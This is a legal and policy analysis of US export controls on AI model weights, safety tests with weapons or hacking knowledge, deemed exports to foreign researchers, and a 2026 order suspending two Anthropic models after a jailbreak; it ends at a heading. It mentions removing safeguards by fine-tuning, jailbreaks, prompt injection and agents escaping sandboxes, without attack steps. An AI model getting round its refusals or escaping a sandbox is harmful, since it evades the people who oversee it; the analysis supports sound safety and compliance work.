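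Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can add filters, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. It can't do this once someone else has the weights, and that person can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. This is a good reason to treat weights more strictly than API access. BIS also hoped that holding back the newest weights would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread.

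The Biden administration combined these security arguments with an industrial one. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet that accompanied the rule, warned that countries of concern were already using AI, some of it American, for purposes such as mass surveillance. It also called for the world's AI to run "on American rails". These two aims conflict to some extent, since a country that can't get American models may turn to someone else's.

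Many critics objected to the threshold. Christopher Kanan, an AI professor at the University of Rochester who had led research at a medical AI company, told BIS that the rule wrongly assumed that larger models automatically become dangerous. BIS claimed only that computation was a "reasonable proxy" for performance, but a capable model is not necessarily dangerous. The strongest objection is that the threshold could miss small but dangerous models. BIS's own example of a threat was a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, and such a specialized model may need far less than 10²⁶ operations. A computation threshold is simple to apply, but it is a poor way to find the models most useful for making a particular weapon.

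It is also doubtful that the control would have changed much. BIS acknowledged that developers already held their most advanced weights closely, as one would expect given their cost. A license requirement does not prevent theft, but the security standards would have made it harder at some overseas data centers and may have been the most useful part of the weight controls.

BIS accepted that nobody would have a reason to steal a closed model once an open-weight model matched it, so the control could protect only the lead that closed models had over open ones. BIS did not restrict open models, partly because independent groups use them in safety research to study risks and develop defenses. It considered their benefits greater than their risks "for now".

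The control would have burdened safety researchers abroad who needed a closed model's weights. An interpretability team has to see a model's internal activity, and an API normally shows only its replies. A team studying whether further training can remove a model's safeguards may also need the weights, unless the developer offers suitable tools. A team in London might have met the conditions for the license exception at some expense, but a team in Zurich would have faced a presumption of denial however good its security was. On balance, the case for protecting advanced weights is strong, but the rule relied too much on where a recipient had its headquarters and left too little room for trustworthy research bodies in countries the exception didn't cover.

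### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to start complying with most of the rule. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. It also promised to formalize the rescission in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and to issue a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The firm's later *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from US allies and partners over the rule's effects.

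The formal rescission took another 18 months. The Federal Register's record for the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) lists 67 public comments and a planned rulemaking whose title begins "Rescinding". Until BIS completed the rescission, 4E091 stayed in the regulations, so the control list still included a worldwide license requirement for advanced weights that the agency had said it would not enforce.

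BIS's promise not to enforce the requirement was not a license, and an agency can change its enforcement policy more easily than its regulations. A lab that sent controlled weights abroad in this period without a license or an exception was relying on BIS to keep that promise. Morrison Foerster also describes uncertainty about whether the parts of the rule that had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations still held.

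GAO considered the non-enforcement policy in decision B-337935. GAO gives Congress legal opinions but can't repeal a regulation or make an agency enforce one, so removing 4E091 from the list still required a new rule from BIS.

That rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS used it to formally rescind the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, and stated that the government had never enforced them. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately while BIS collects comments and considers changes. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

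BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule, both about chips. Morrison Foerster identifies them as a license exception for companies that develop, produce or store advanced chips, and the worldwide reach of the rule that brings certain foreign-made chips under the EAR. The separate provision for foreign-made weights covered only weights listed in 4E091, so it no longer covers anything. If a Japanese company trains a model in Tokyo on chips made with US technology, that provision no longer brings the weights under the EAR.

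The new controls in the November rule also target computing power. BIS added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excluded US-headquartered companies, subject to reporting. It also restricted overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this restriction as the rule's main purpose. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) The government has returned to making it harder for rivals to train advanced models. It has dropped the list-based control on sending them a finished model's weights, and none of these provisions replaces it.

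### The status of closed weights now

Unpublished model weights no longer have their own entry on the control list, but they are still subject to the EAR. Under section 748.3 of the EAR, the weights of a general-purpose model are now likely classified as EAR99, so a lab can send them to most destinations without a license.

This conclusion is only likely, because another entry might describe the weights of a specialized model. For example, a model built for a listed military or nuclear purpose would need a separate check against the entries for that field, and possibly against another agency's rules. BIS can also add weights back to the list, or tell a single company by letter that it needs a license, as it told Anthropic in June 2026.

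The removal also reopened the question of whether model weights are technology or software. The letter E in 4E091 marked them as technology, even though BIS described AI models as "software programs" in its explanation of the rule. No remaining list entry directly classifies the weights of a general-purpose model as either. The classification could matter when a lab shows weights to a foreign colleague in the United States, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

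### One transfer under both sets of rules

Suppose the California lab wants to send the full weights of its best closed model to a foreign government's AI safety institute for examination before release. The lab used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model, well more than it would need to match any open model. The table compares three possible recipients, assuming that the weights are EAR99 today and that BIS has not sent the lab a letter about them.

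| Location of the institute | If BIS had enforced the 2025 rule | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| London | License exception available if the storage facility met the security standards | No license needed unless the recipient or use is restricted |
| Singapore | License needed, with a presumption of denial | No license needed unless the recipient or use is restricted |
| Beijing | License needed, with a presumption of denial | Depends on the institute's identity, its military ties and its plans for the weights |

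The London transfer would have been lawful under the 2025 rule, but probably slow to arrange. The safety institute is a research body and might not have had a data center with the required guards, staff vetting and outside assessment. It could have used a commercial facility that met the standards. Or its permanent staff could have inspected the weights at the lab's offices in California, since the deemed-export exemption appears to cover employees of a British institution. The EAR no longer specify security measures, so the lab can now choose its own, though it still has strong commercial reasons to insist on good ones.

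The change is much larger for Singapore. Under the 2025 rule, the lab would have had to persuade BIS to overcome its presumption of denial before sending the weights, and the exemption for inspecting the weights in California would not have covered the Singapore institute's staff. The lab could have offered API access instead, which would have been enough to test the model's refusals but not for most interpretability work. Now the lab can normally send the weights without applying to BIS, but the November 2026 rule may require a license for any advanced chips the institute needs to import to run the model.

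The lab also has to consider what happens to the weights after delivery. Under the 2025 rule, the London institute would have needed a license to pass them on to its partner in Singapore, even though it had received them lawfully. Today the institute must still check whether the next recipient or use is restricted, but it no longer needs a license merely because the recipient is in Singapore.

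## Safety tests that contain controlled weapons or hacking knowledge

The Commerce Control List has entries for knowledge about making chemical and biological weapons and about breaking into computers. AI developers test whether their models could help someone do these things, and a good test may contain the same controlled knowledge. The list has no entry for alignment methods and no longer has one for the weights of general-purpose models, so a lab might need a license to send a safety test to a country where it could send the model itself without one.

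The answer key is the part of a test most likely to contain controlled knowledge. Graders may also have sample answers from experts, and the test records may include correct, detailed replies from the model, although it is disputed whether a model's replies count as technology. The lab's protective purpose does not exempt any of this material. At most, it may help persuade BIS to grant a license.

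### Chemical, biological, nuclear and military knowledge

The main rule on chemical and biological knowledge is section 742.2 of the EAR, part of BIS's *Control Policy*. The technology entries it covers include:

- 1E001 and 1E351, for producing or disposing of listed pathogens, toxins, genetic elements and precursor chemicals (the ingredients of chemical weapons)
- 1E350, for designing, equipping and operating plants that make those precursors, including staff training and advice on specific problems
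- 2E001, 2E002 and 2E301, for developing, producing or using listed equipment that can make chemical or biological agents

These entries mostly cover how to make, handle or operate something. A question about the symptoms of a poison or the history of a weapons program probably falls outside the entries, because it does not help anyone produce a listed item. Asking why a production step keeps failing comes much closer to the controlled knowledge, and such questions are also the best test of whether a model could help a weapon maker.

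Exporters need a license to send most of this technology to any country outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological items. The group includes the United Kingdom, Japan and India, but not Singapore or China. Exporters need a license to send production technology for two listed toxins even to close allies. This stricter rule applied to all the listed pathogens and toxins until BIS relaxed it in December 2023 (Federal Register, 2023).

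BIS reviews applications case by case and denies a license if the export would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. It considers the country's nonproliferation record, the recipient's ability to store the item securely and any promises about its use. A foreign safety institute with good security could make a reasonable case. BIS also applies a second set of criteria to applications for China, and it generally reviews those for Russia and Belarus under a policy of denial.

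Two agencies share control of nuclear knowledge. Sharing a test question about enriching uranium may require authorization from the Energy Department under its part 810 rules. BIS controls technology for other items that could be significant for nuclear explosives. Depending on the item, the exporter needs a license either for most countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group or only for a shorter list of destinations that includes China. Much information about nuclear weapon design is also classified, and an export license would not make sharing it lawful.

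The arms regulations, ITAR, may also apply. *Export Controlled Materials*, guidance from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), quotes the US Munitions List entry for biological agents modified to cause more casualties. A test about how to make a pathogen a more effective weapon could therefore contain "technical data" that falls under ITAR instead of the EAR.

### What the hacking rules control

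The entries on hacking come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agree on common export control lists. In 2013, the group added controls on "intrusion software" and related tools. BIS proposed adopting them in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) and received almost 300 comments. Many commenters warned that controlling technology for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate security research. For example, a researcher who explains to a foreign company how an attack on its product works may be sharing such technology.

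The United States went back to the group and negotiated a narrower text, which the group published in December 2017. The new text limited the entries for tools, exempted ordinary software updates, and excluded technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. BIS adopted this version in *Information Security Controls* (2021), and the controls took effect in March 2022.

Under BIS's definition, intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that the program carries out outside instructions.

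Surprisingly, the entries do not control intrusion software itself. They control the tools and knowledge around it:

- 4A005 and 4D004 cover equipment and software specially designed to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software.
- 4E001.a covers technology for developing, producing or using those tools.
- 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software.

BIS confirms in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that these entries do not control exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, even if they are unpublished. A military exploit may fall under ITAR, however. The entries also do not cover vulnerability scanners that find weaknesses without exploiting them. Tools with certain encryption or password-cracking functions usually fall under the encryption entries instead.

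Suppose the California lab has a test in which a model must break into a practice computer. The lab would need to classify each part of the test separately. The reference solution, a working exploit, is probably EAR99. An unpublished guide that teaches graders how to write exploits that get past the computer's defenses may fall under 4E001.c. The program that runs the test is probably not controlled if it only gives the model a command line and records what happens. It may fall under 4D004 if the lab built it specially to generate exploits and launch them at targets.

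### License Exception ACE and vulnerability disclosure

BIS created a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), to keep the controls from obstructing ordinary security work. A lab with a controlled tool or guide would take the following steps:

1. Check whether the material is published or otherwise outside the EAR.
2. If it is technology under 4E001, check whether the lab is sharing it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". If so, 4E001 does not apply, and the technology is probably EAR99.
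3. If the material is still controlled, check whether ACE covers the recipient.
4. Check that the lab does not know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission. ACE is unavailable if so.

The current text of eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* bars exports to the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and Cuba, and most exports to government users from a longer list of countries, including China. Government users include state-operated research institutions and people who act on a government's behalf. Private recipients in China qualify only if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if they are in a favored class, such as banks, insurers, civil medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies.

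The table applies these rules to four recipients, assuming that no other restriction applies and that the lab has no reason to expect misuse.

| Recipient and purpose | Attack tool under 4D004 | Technology under 4E001 |
|---|---|---|
| British company, to test its own security | ACE available | ACE available |
| Private Chinese company, for general research | License needed | License needed |
| Private Chinese company, to fix a flaw in its product | ACE available | Not controlled under 4E001 |
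| Chinese government laboratory, to fix a flaw in its product | License needed | Not controlled under 4E001 |

BIS's guidance on the government laboratory is confusing. BIS says in one answer that exports to such users need a license even for vulnerability disclosure, but it explained in the 2021 rule that the exclusion in 4E001 applies regardless of the recipient. The best reading is that the laboratory can receive the technology, but not the tool, without a license under this entry.

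One company objected that having to check researchers' government ties before talking to them would discourage collaboration across borders. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2022), BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to do this, but kept the requirement so that foreign governments could not obtain controlled items through intermediaries. It expected the burden to be small, having estimated in 2021 that the rule would add 170 license applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. A commenter called the cost a gross underestimate but offered no other figure.

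### Reporting a flaw in a foreign AI model

If the California lab discovers a jailbreak that makes the Beijing lab's model answer dangerous requests, the hacking entries probably do not cover a private report of it, so the lab would not need the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure. Intrusion software has to be software, and a jailbreak is usually ordinary text. BIS defines protective countermeasures as techniques for the safe execution of code, and a model's refusal to answer a question does not fit that description well. BIS also advises that a researcher may privately send a foreign company both a vulnerability and the exploit that proves it.

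Some flaws in AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer, are closer to what the entries cover. For example, an agent might escape from its sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine. BIS names sandboxing as an example of a protective countermeasure, so a detailed explanation of how to write code that defeats the sandbox could be technology under 4E001.c.

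The exclusion would probably cover such a report to the agent's developer. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. BIS gives software developers as an example of people who may be responsible and does not require the developer to be American.

The wording still leaves some doubt because the EAR do not define "vulnerability". In one of its answers, BIS describes it as a weakness in a vendor's software or hardware. A bug in the sandbox's code clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a model's tendency to obey hidden instructions on a web page does, because that tendency comes from training and BIS has not settled whether model weights are software. The purpose of the exclusion favors a broad reading, but a lab that wants certainty would have to ask BIS.

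It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for fixing an open-weight model. The developer can correct the next version but can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs one of those copies can add its own protections, so a report to that company should arguably qualify too.

Sharing the same information more widely is riskier. If the California lab suspects that several companies' models have the flaw, it can probably report the flaw to each of them for repair. But it can't rely on the exclusion to send controlled technology to a foreign research group that only studies such flaws. Commenters on the 2021 rule asked BIS to cover routine sharing of this kind. BIS declined in its 2022 final rule because it thought much of the information they had in mind was not controlled anyway. Research that the lab is free to publish may still be outside the EAR.

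A more serious gap is that the exclusion applies only to the hacking entries. The California lab may want to prove that the jailbreak works by attaching a transcript in which the Beijing model explains how to produce a listed toxin. If that explanation is controlled technology, the lab may need a license to send it to Beijing, because section 742.2 has no exclusion for reporting flaws. The rules could therefore stop a lab from showing a developer what the developer's own model wrote, which would be an odd result. The lab can usually avoid the problem by describing the reply in general terms and sending the jailbreak so that the developer can reproduce the reply.

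### A textbook test, an expert test and a filter

A multiple-choice test built entirely from textbooks is the easiest weapons test to share. Its facts are already published, and section 734.7 does not treat published facts differently when someone collects them in one place. The same is true if the lab keeps its questions private, as long as the questions and answers reveal nothing beyond the textbooks.

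Few makers of such tests have publicly explained how they deal with export control. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, is an exception. The team removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive, and two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question. Finally, the team worked with outside lawyers to assess whether publication would comply with ITAR and the EAR. This legal review was sensible because the questions were still unpublished, and some might have gone beyond the public literature.

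The same precautions limit what the test can measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the chemistry part and says that its 408 questions target background or component knowledge and leave out information too sensitive to release. A high score does not by itself show that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. A foreign lab can freely use the test as a first check, but would need a more demanding one to determine whether a model could give such help.

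A private test written with weapons experts may be more informative because it can include practical knowledge the experts have never published, but that knowledge also makes the test much harder to share. If the answer key explains how to produce a listed pathogen, the California lab could probably send it to a safety institute in London without a license under section 742.2, but not to one in Singapore or Beijing. Instructions for producing either of the two specially controlled toxins would need a license even for London. Any questions that fall under ITAR or the part 810 rules would need separate review by State or Energy.

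The lab could remove the controlled items and send the rest, or share only the scores, which do not reveal how to make a weapon. It could also keep the answer key in California and test the foreign institute's model over the internet. According to BIS, running a hacking tool from a server in the United States is not an export of the tool. The questions would still reach the foreign model's servers, so the lab would have to make sure they contained no controlled technology.

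The last example is a filter, a small model that the lab has trained on weapons questions and answers to block similar requests. If the lab sends the filter's weights to the Beijing lab without the training data, the weights are probably EAR99. The filter returns a risk score, not an explanation of how to make a weapon, and a person could not follow its weights as instructions.

Leaving out the training data does not always remove the knowledge, though. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes an experiment with Evo 2, an AI model of genetic sequences whose original training data excluded viruses that infect humans. Further training on some of those viruses made it better at predicting the sequences of others it had not seen. This shows that a model can carry useful knowledge from sensitive data, although the experiment did not involve a filter. A filter that can also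 write text might reproduce parts of its training material, and sharing it could then amount to sharing controlled technology. The lab could reduce this risk by sending a version that can only return a score and testing whether anyone can extract the training data from it. It should also check the instructions that come with the filter, since a detailed list of what to block may reveal more than the weights do.

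## Deemed exports: sharing with foreign colleagues inside the United States

The California lab can export a safety method without sending anything out of the country. If it shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in its own office, the EAR treat this as an export to China, and the lab may need a license. This rule matters in AI because American labs recruit researchers from around the world.

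### What counts as a release

Section 734.13 of the EAR defines a deemed export as a release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Section 734.15 defines a release as either an inspection that reveals the technology or source code or a spoken or written exchange of it. A lab can therefore release a training method without handing over a file, for example in a code review, a chat message or a talk at a whiteboard.

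Inspecting an item counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code. In its 2016 rule on definitions, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release the technology needed to develop or produce it. For example, a visitor who glances at training code on a screen probably learns nothing, but one who reads it may learn a lot. Three commenters worried that the regulation did not make this explicit enough, but BIS did not change the wording.

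Potential access alone is not a release. If a controlled document sits on a shared drive where a foreign employee could open it but never does, the lab has not released it. But the release happens as soon as the employee opens the file, so a careful lab would restrict access to the folder.

The rule covers source code but not object code, probably because people can learn how a program works by reading its source code, much as they could from a technical document. Harvard Law Review notes that people can reconstruct source code from object code, but only with difficulty. Under the rule, the lab may let a foreign employee in California run a compiled program even if it would need a license to show the employee the source code. Emailing the compiled program to Beijing would still be an export.

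Model weights are hard to classify because, like object code, they mean little to a human reader. The Harvard essay concludes that giving someone direct access to weights is probably a release of technology, and a cautious lab should assume that it is.

### Which country counts

A deemed export is treated as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, give the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. If that person later comes to the United States, sharing technology with them still counts as an export to the United Kingdom as long as they keep their British residency. For someone with two citizenships, the more recent one determines the country.

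By the same reasoning, a Chinese citizen with permanent residency in Canada counts as Canadian. Someone who left China as a child but never obtained citizenship or permanent residency elsewhere still counts as Chinese. If a person's status is uncertain, BIS will look at family, professional, financial and employment ties. In 2016, commenters complained that it can be hard to tell whether someone is a permanent resident of a foreign country. BIS agreed but left the problem for a later rule.

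The arms regulations (ITAR) are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that they treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. If a safety test contained ITAR technical data, sharing it with the Chinese-Canadian researcher would count as an export to both China and Canada.

US permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people who have received asylum are not foreign persons under the EAR. The exemption probably exists because the deemed-export rule is meant for foreigners who may take knowledge home, but a permanent resident has a right to stay in the United States indefinitely. The exemption begins only when the government grants the status, so a pending application does not qualify someone.

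### A Chinese researcher at a US lab

Suppose the California lab wants to hire a Chinese citizen on a work visa to study why models sometimes deceive their users. The EAR do not regulate hiring, so the lab does not need BIS's permission to employ her. But it may have to consider export control before she arrives. The New Mexico Consortium, a research organization, explains in its guidance *Deemed Export* that petitions for certain work visas require the employer to certify whether it will need a license to release technology to the worker.

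Once she starts, she may read anything the lab or anyone else has published, because published material is not subject to the EAR. Neither are unpublished results from fundamental research that the lab is free to publish, so her colleagues may discuss those with her too.

The weights of the lab's general-purpose models and much of its secret alignment work are probably EAR99. The lab normally needs no license to share EAR99 technology with a Chinese citizen in California. She can learn the lab's refusal training method and examine the internal activity of its best model. The lab still has to check whether the recipient or use is restricted, as it might be if she also works for a Chinese military institute.

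A lab generally needs a license to share technology on the control list with a foreign colleague if it would need one to send the same technology to her home country. For example, if a colleague from China is working on a project that requires an unpublished answer key on how to produce a listed pathogen, the lab needs a license to show her the key because it would need one to send the key to China.

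Advanced chip technology is a surprising exception, which the researcher might encounter if the lab designs its own chips and wants to build safety features into them. *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), an audit report by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, explains that BIS has excluded deemed exports from its main license requirement for this technology since October 2022. Companies therefore did not need a license under that rule to share technology and source code for advanced chips with Chinese nationals in the United States.

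The exclusion removes only one license requirement, and the same technology may still need a license under another. BIS also changed the chip controls in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that the changes include the controls on related software and technology. A lab should confirm that the exclusion still applies before relying on it.

Finally, BIS can send the lab a letter that imposes a license requirement on an item that would otherwise be EAR99, as it did in the June 2026 order that also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If the letter covers releases of a model to foreign persons, the lab must withhold the weights from the researcher until it gets a license. She may still read published papers about the model. It is disputed whether she may type questions into it, because she would see only its answers.

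### A green card, a student visit and a call from Shanghai

The table shows how the result changes if the researcher gets a green card, or if she keeps her work visa but joins a meeting by video from Shanghai. It assumes she has no ties to a restricted organization and plans no forbidden use.

| Material | Work visa, in California | Green card, in California | Work visa, on a call from Shanghai |
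|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | No license | No license | No license |
| EAR99 training method | No license | No license | No license |
| Controlled advanced chip technology | No license under the main chip rule if the exclusion still applies | No license | License needed |
| Unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen | License needed | No license | License needed |
| Weights covered by a BIS letter on releases to foreign persons | License needed | No license | License needed |

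A green card makes the largest difference because she would no longer count as a foreign person. The lab could then show her the pathogen answer key without a license from BIS, although she would still need one to send the key to China.

The call from Shanghai is an ordinary export because the technology leaves the United States. Boston College lists video sessions among the ways this can happen. The call is an export even though the researcher is the lab's own employee and heard the same material in California a week earlier. Encrypting the call would not change this, because she would still receive the technology in a form she can understand. A green card would not be enough by itself, since its exemption covers only transfers inside the United States.

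A visiting student from a Chinese university is also a foreign person, and the lab can generally share the same things with the student as with the researcher on a work visa. The EAR also exclude what an academic institution teaches in its catalog courses and their associated laboratories. A university may therefore teach the student controlled material in a course, even if the lab would need a license to teach the same material in a private seminar.

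The student's ties to the home university may cause more trouble. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* discuss an Indian visitor on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List. Because the visitor still works for that organization, BIS treats sharing technology with the visitor as sharing it with the organization, and requires a license even for technology not otherwise controlled for India. Past employment there does not trigger this requirement. If the visiting student is also a paid employee of a listed Chinese university, the lab may therefore need a license to explain even an EAR99 safety method. It is less clear whether the lab would need one for a student who is only enrolled there.

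### Deemed reexports

Similar rules apply to foreign organizations. If the California lab lawfully sends controlled technology to a safety institute in London, and the institute shows it to a Chinese employee, this can be a deemed reexport to China. Section 734.20 makes several exceptions. The institute needs no further license if the lab could have sent the technology to the employee's own country without one. It may also share the technology with a permanent, regular employee who is a citizen only of certain close US allies, if the sharing takes place in one of those countries or the United States.

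The institute may even be able to share it with a permanent Chinese employee if it screens the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, obtains a nondisclosure agreement, keeps records and has effective procedures against diversion. Substantive contacts include regular travel to such a country and continuing contact with its nationals, so an employee who often visits relatives in China may fail the screening unless BIS decides otherwise.

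The London institute can sometimes clear a Chinese employee by examining that person's circumstances, but the California lab can't use this procedure because section 734.20 applies only to organizations outside the United States. The lab would have to apply for a license to show the same technology to a Chinese employee in its own office.

### How BIS handles applications

BIS explains how to apply for a license in *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). The agency reviews the kind of personal information found in a résumé and, in some cases, also requires a plan for controlling access to the technology. The plan covers physical security, information security, staff screening and training.

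BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* puts the average processing time for all licenses in calendar year 2025 at 62 days, with about 30,500 applications processed. According to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, BIS processed 37,943 applications that year in an average of 38 days. It approved 85 percent, returned 13 percent without action and denied 2 percent. Some applicants may wait much longer. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that soon after the Trump administration took office, it told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and that the pause lasted months.

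Applications involving China are less likely to succeed. Shepardson (2023) reported for Reuters that BIS and other agencies reviewed 5,064 of them in 2022 and denied or returned about 26 percent. Sumaira FH (2023), in *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022*, quotes an official's testimony that this total included deemed exports. The Inspector General's figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 are similar, with BIS approving 17,801 of 24,048 applications for China (74 percent).

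These totals are only a rough guide for the California lab because they combine deemed exports with shipments of goods. BIS has published separate deemed-export statistics for 2018 to 2022, but it did not yet require a license for any general-purpose AI model in those years, so the statistics can't show how BIS would treat a request to let a Chinese researcher study one.

### Security and the loss of expertise

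The argument for the deemed-export rule is that people can carry knowledge home. BIS argues that working side by side is the most effective way to disclose sensitive know-how. An engineer who has spent a year fixing failed training runs may understand things that no one could learn from a stolen document. If the law covered only shipments and emails, a foreign government could obtain controlled knowledge by sending people to learn it in American labs.

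BIS told the Inspector General that it excluded deemed exports from the chip rule because the security benefits of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese nationals would unlawfully transfer the technology. Public commenters generally supported the exclusion. Commenters warned that a license requirement would interfere with recruitment and force companies to remove experienced employees.

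The Inspector General did not dispute the policy but criticized BIS for relying on companies' internal controls without a program to assess them. The criticism is fair because, although companies have good commercial reasons to protect their secrets, BIS can't know how well they do it without checking. In August 2024, BIS agreed to act on the report's recommendation and planned more outreach to companies.

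Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that a license requirement for model weights might also bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. He expects it to make foreign talent much harder to recruit in the long run. Many AI researchers born abroad would not be directly affected because they have become citizens or permanent residents. But losing even one person can matter if that person knows the faulty system best.

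Suppose BIS sends the California lab a letter because users have found a way around its model's refusals, and the Chinese researcher designed the refusal training. The lab would have to stop showing her the weights just when it needed her help. Sixty-two days is a long time to leave a dangerous flaw in place while waiting for a license. She would also still know what she had already learned about the model. This objection is weaker for knowledge that has long been on the control list, such as how to produce a pathogen, because the lab can apply for a license before it assigns the work.

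In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) favor vetting individual researchers according to risk so that US labs can protect national security and still recruit the best people. This seems better than relying on nationality alone, which puts a new arrival with military ties in the same category as a trusted colleague of ten years. However, a foreign government could later put pressure on someone who passed, perhaps through relatives at home. Vetting would also take too long to begin in an emergency, so it would help only if the lab had done it beforehand and BIS let the vetted employees keep working on the repair.

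## Access to a hosted model: is answering a foreign user an export?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could receive its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order restricted much more than transfers of the weights, because it also covered Anthropic's customers, who receive only the models' answers. Foreign safety researchers usually test closed models through the same kind of access, so it matters to them whether the law treats an answer as an export.

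### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. The order came three days after the release, once the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

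The order was an "is-informed letter", a private notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a license for specified transactions. BIS can send one without publishing a rule or inviting public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

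Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. The letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, to any destination and to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement also covered deemed exports, and so applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it.

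Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA authorizes interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence body. The letter did not rely on ECCN 4E091, the former entry for model weights, which did not restrict API access.

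Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could not exclude only foreign persons. It turned both models off for everyone the same day, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Its other models stayed available. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them.

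### What each side said

The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Rozenshtein describes the government's position as presented by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way he considered grave. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that the letter raised the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models.

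Anthropic described the problem as narrow and the order as disproportionate. It said that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the model had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that developers could hardly release new models if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute.

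The two accounts differ on how serious the problem was and whether Anthropic responded to it properly. Anthropic later tested several less capable models and reported that they could find the same flaws, which supports its view of the severity. The government's view is harder to assess because the letter did not include a technical case. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the evaluations behind the order. They also asked when Commerce had first raised its concerns and whether Anthropic had a chance to address them.

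### The exemption and the withdrawal

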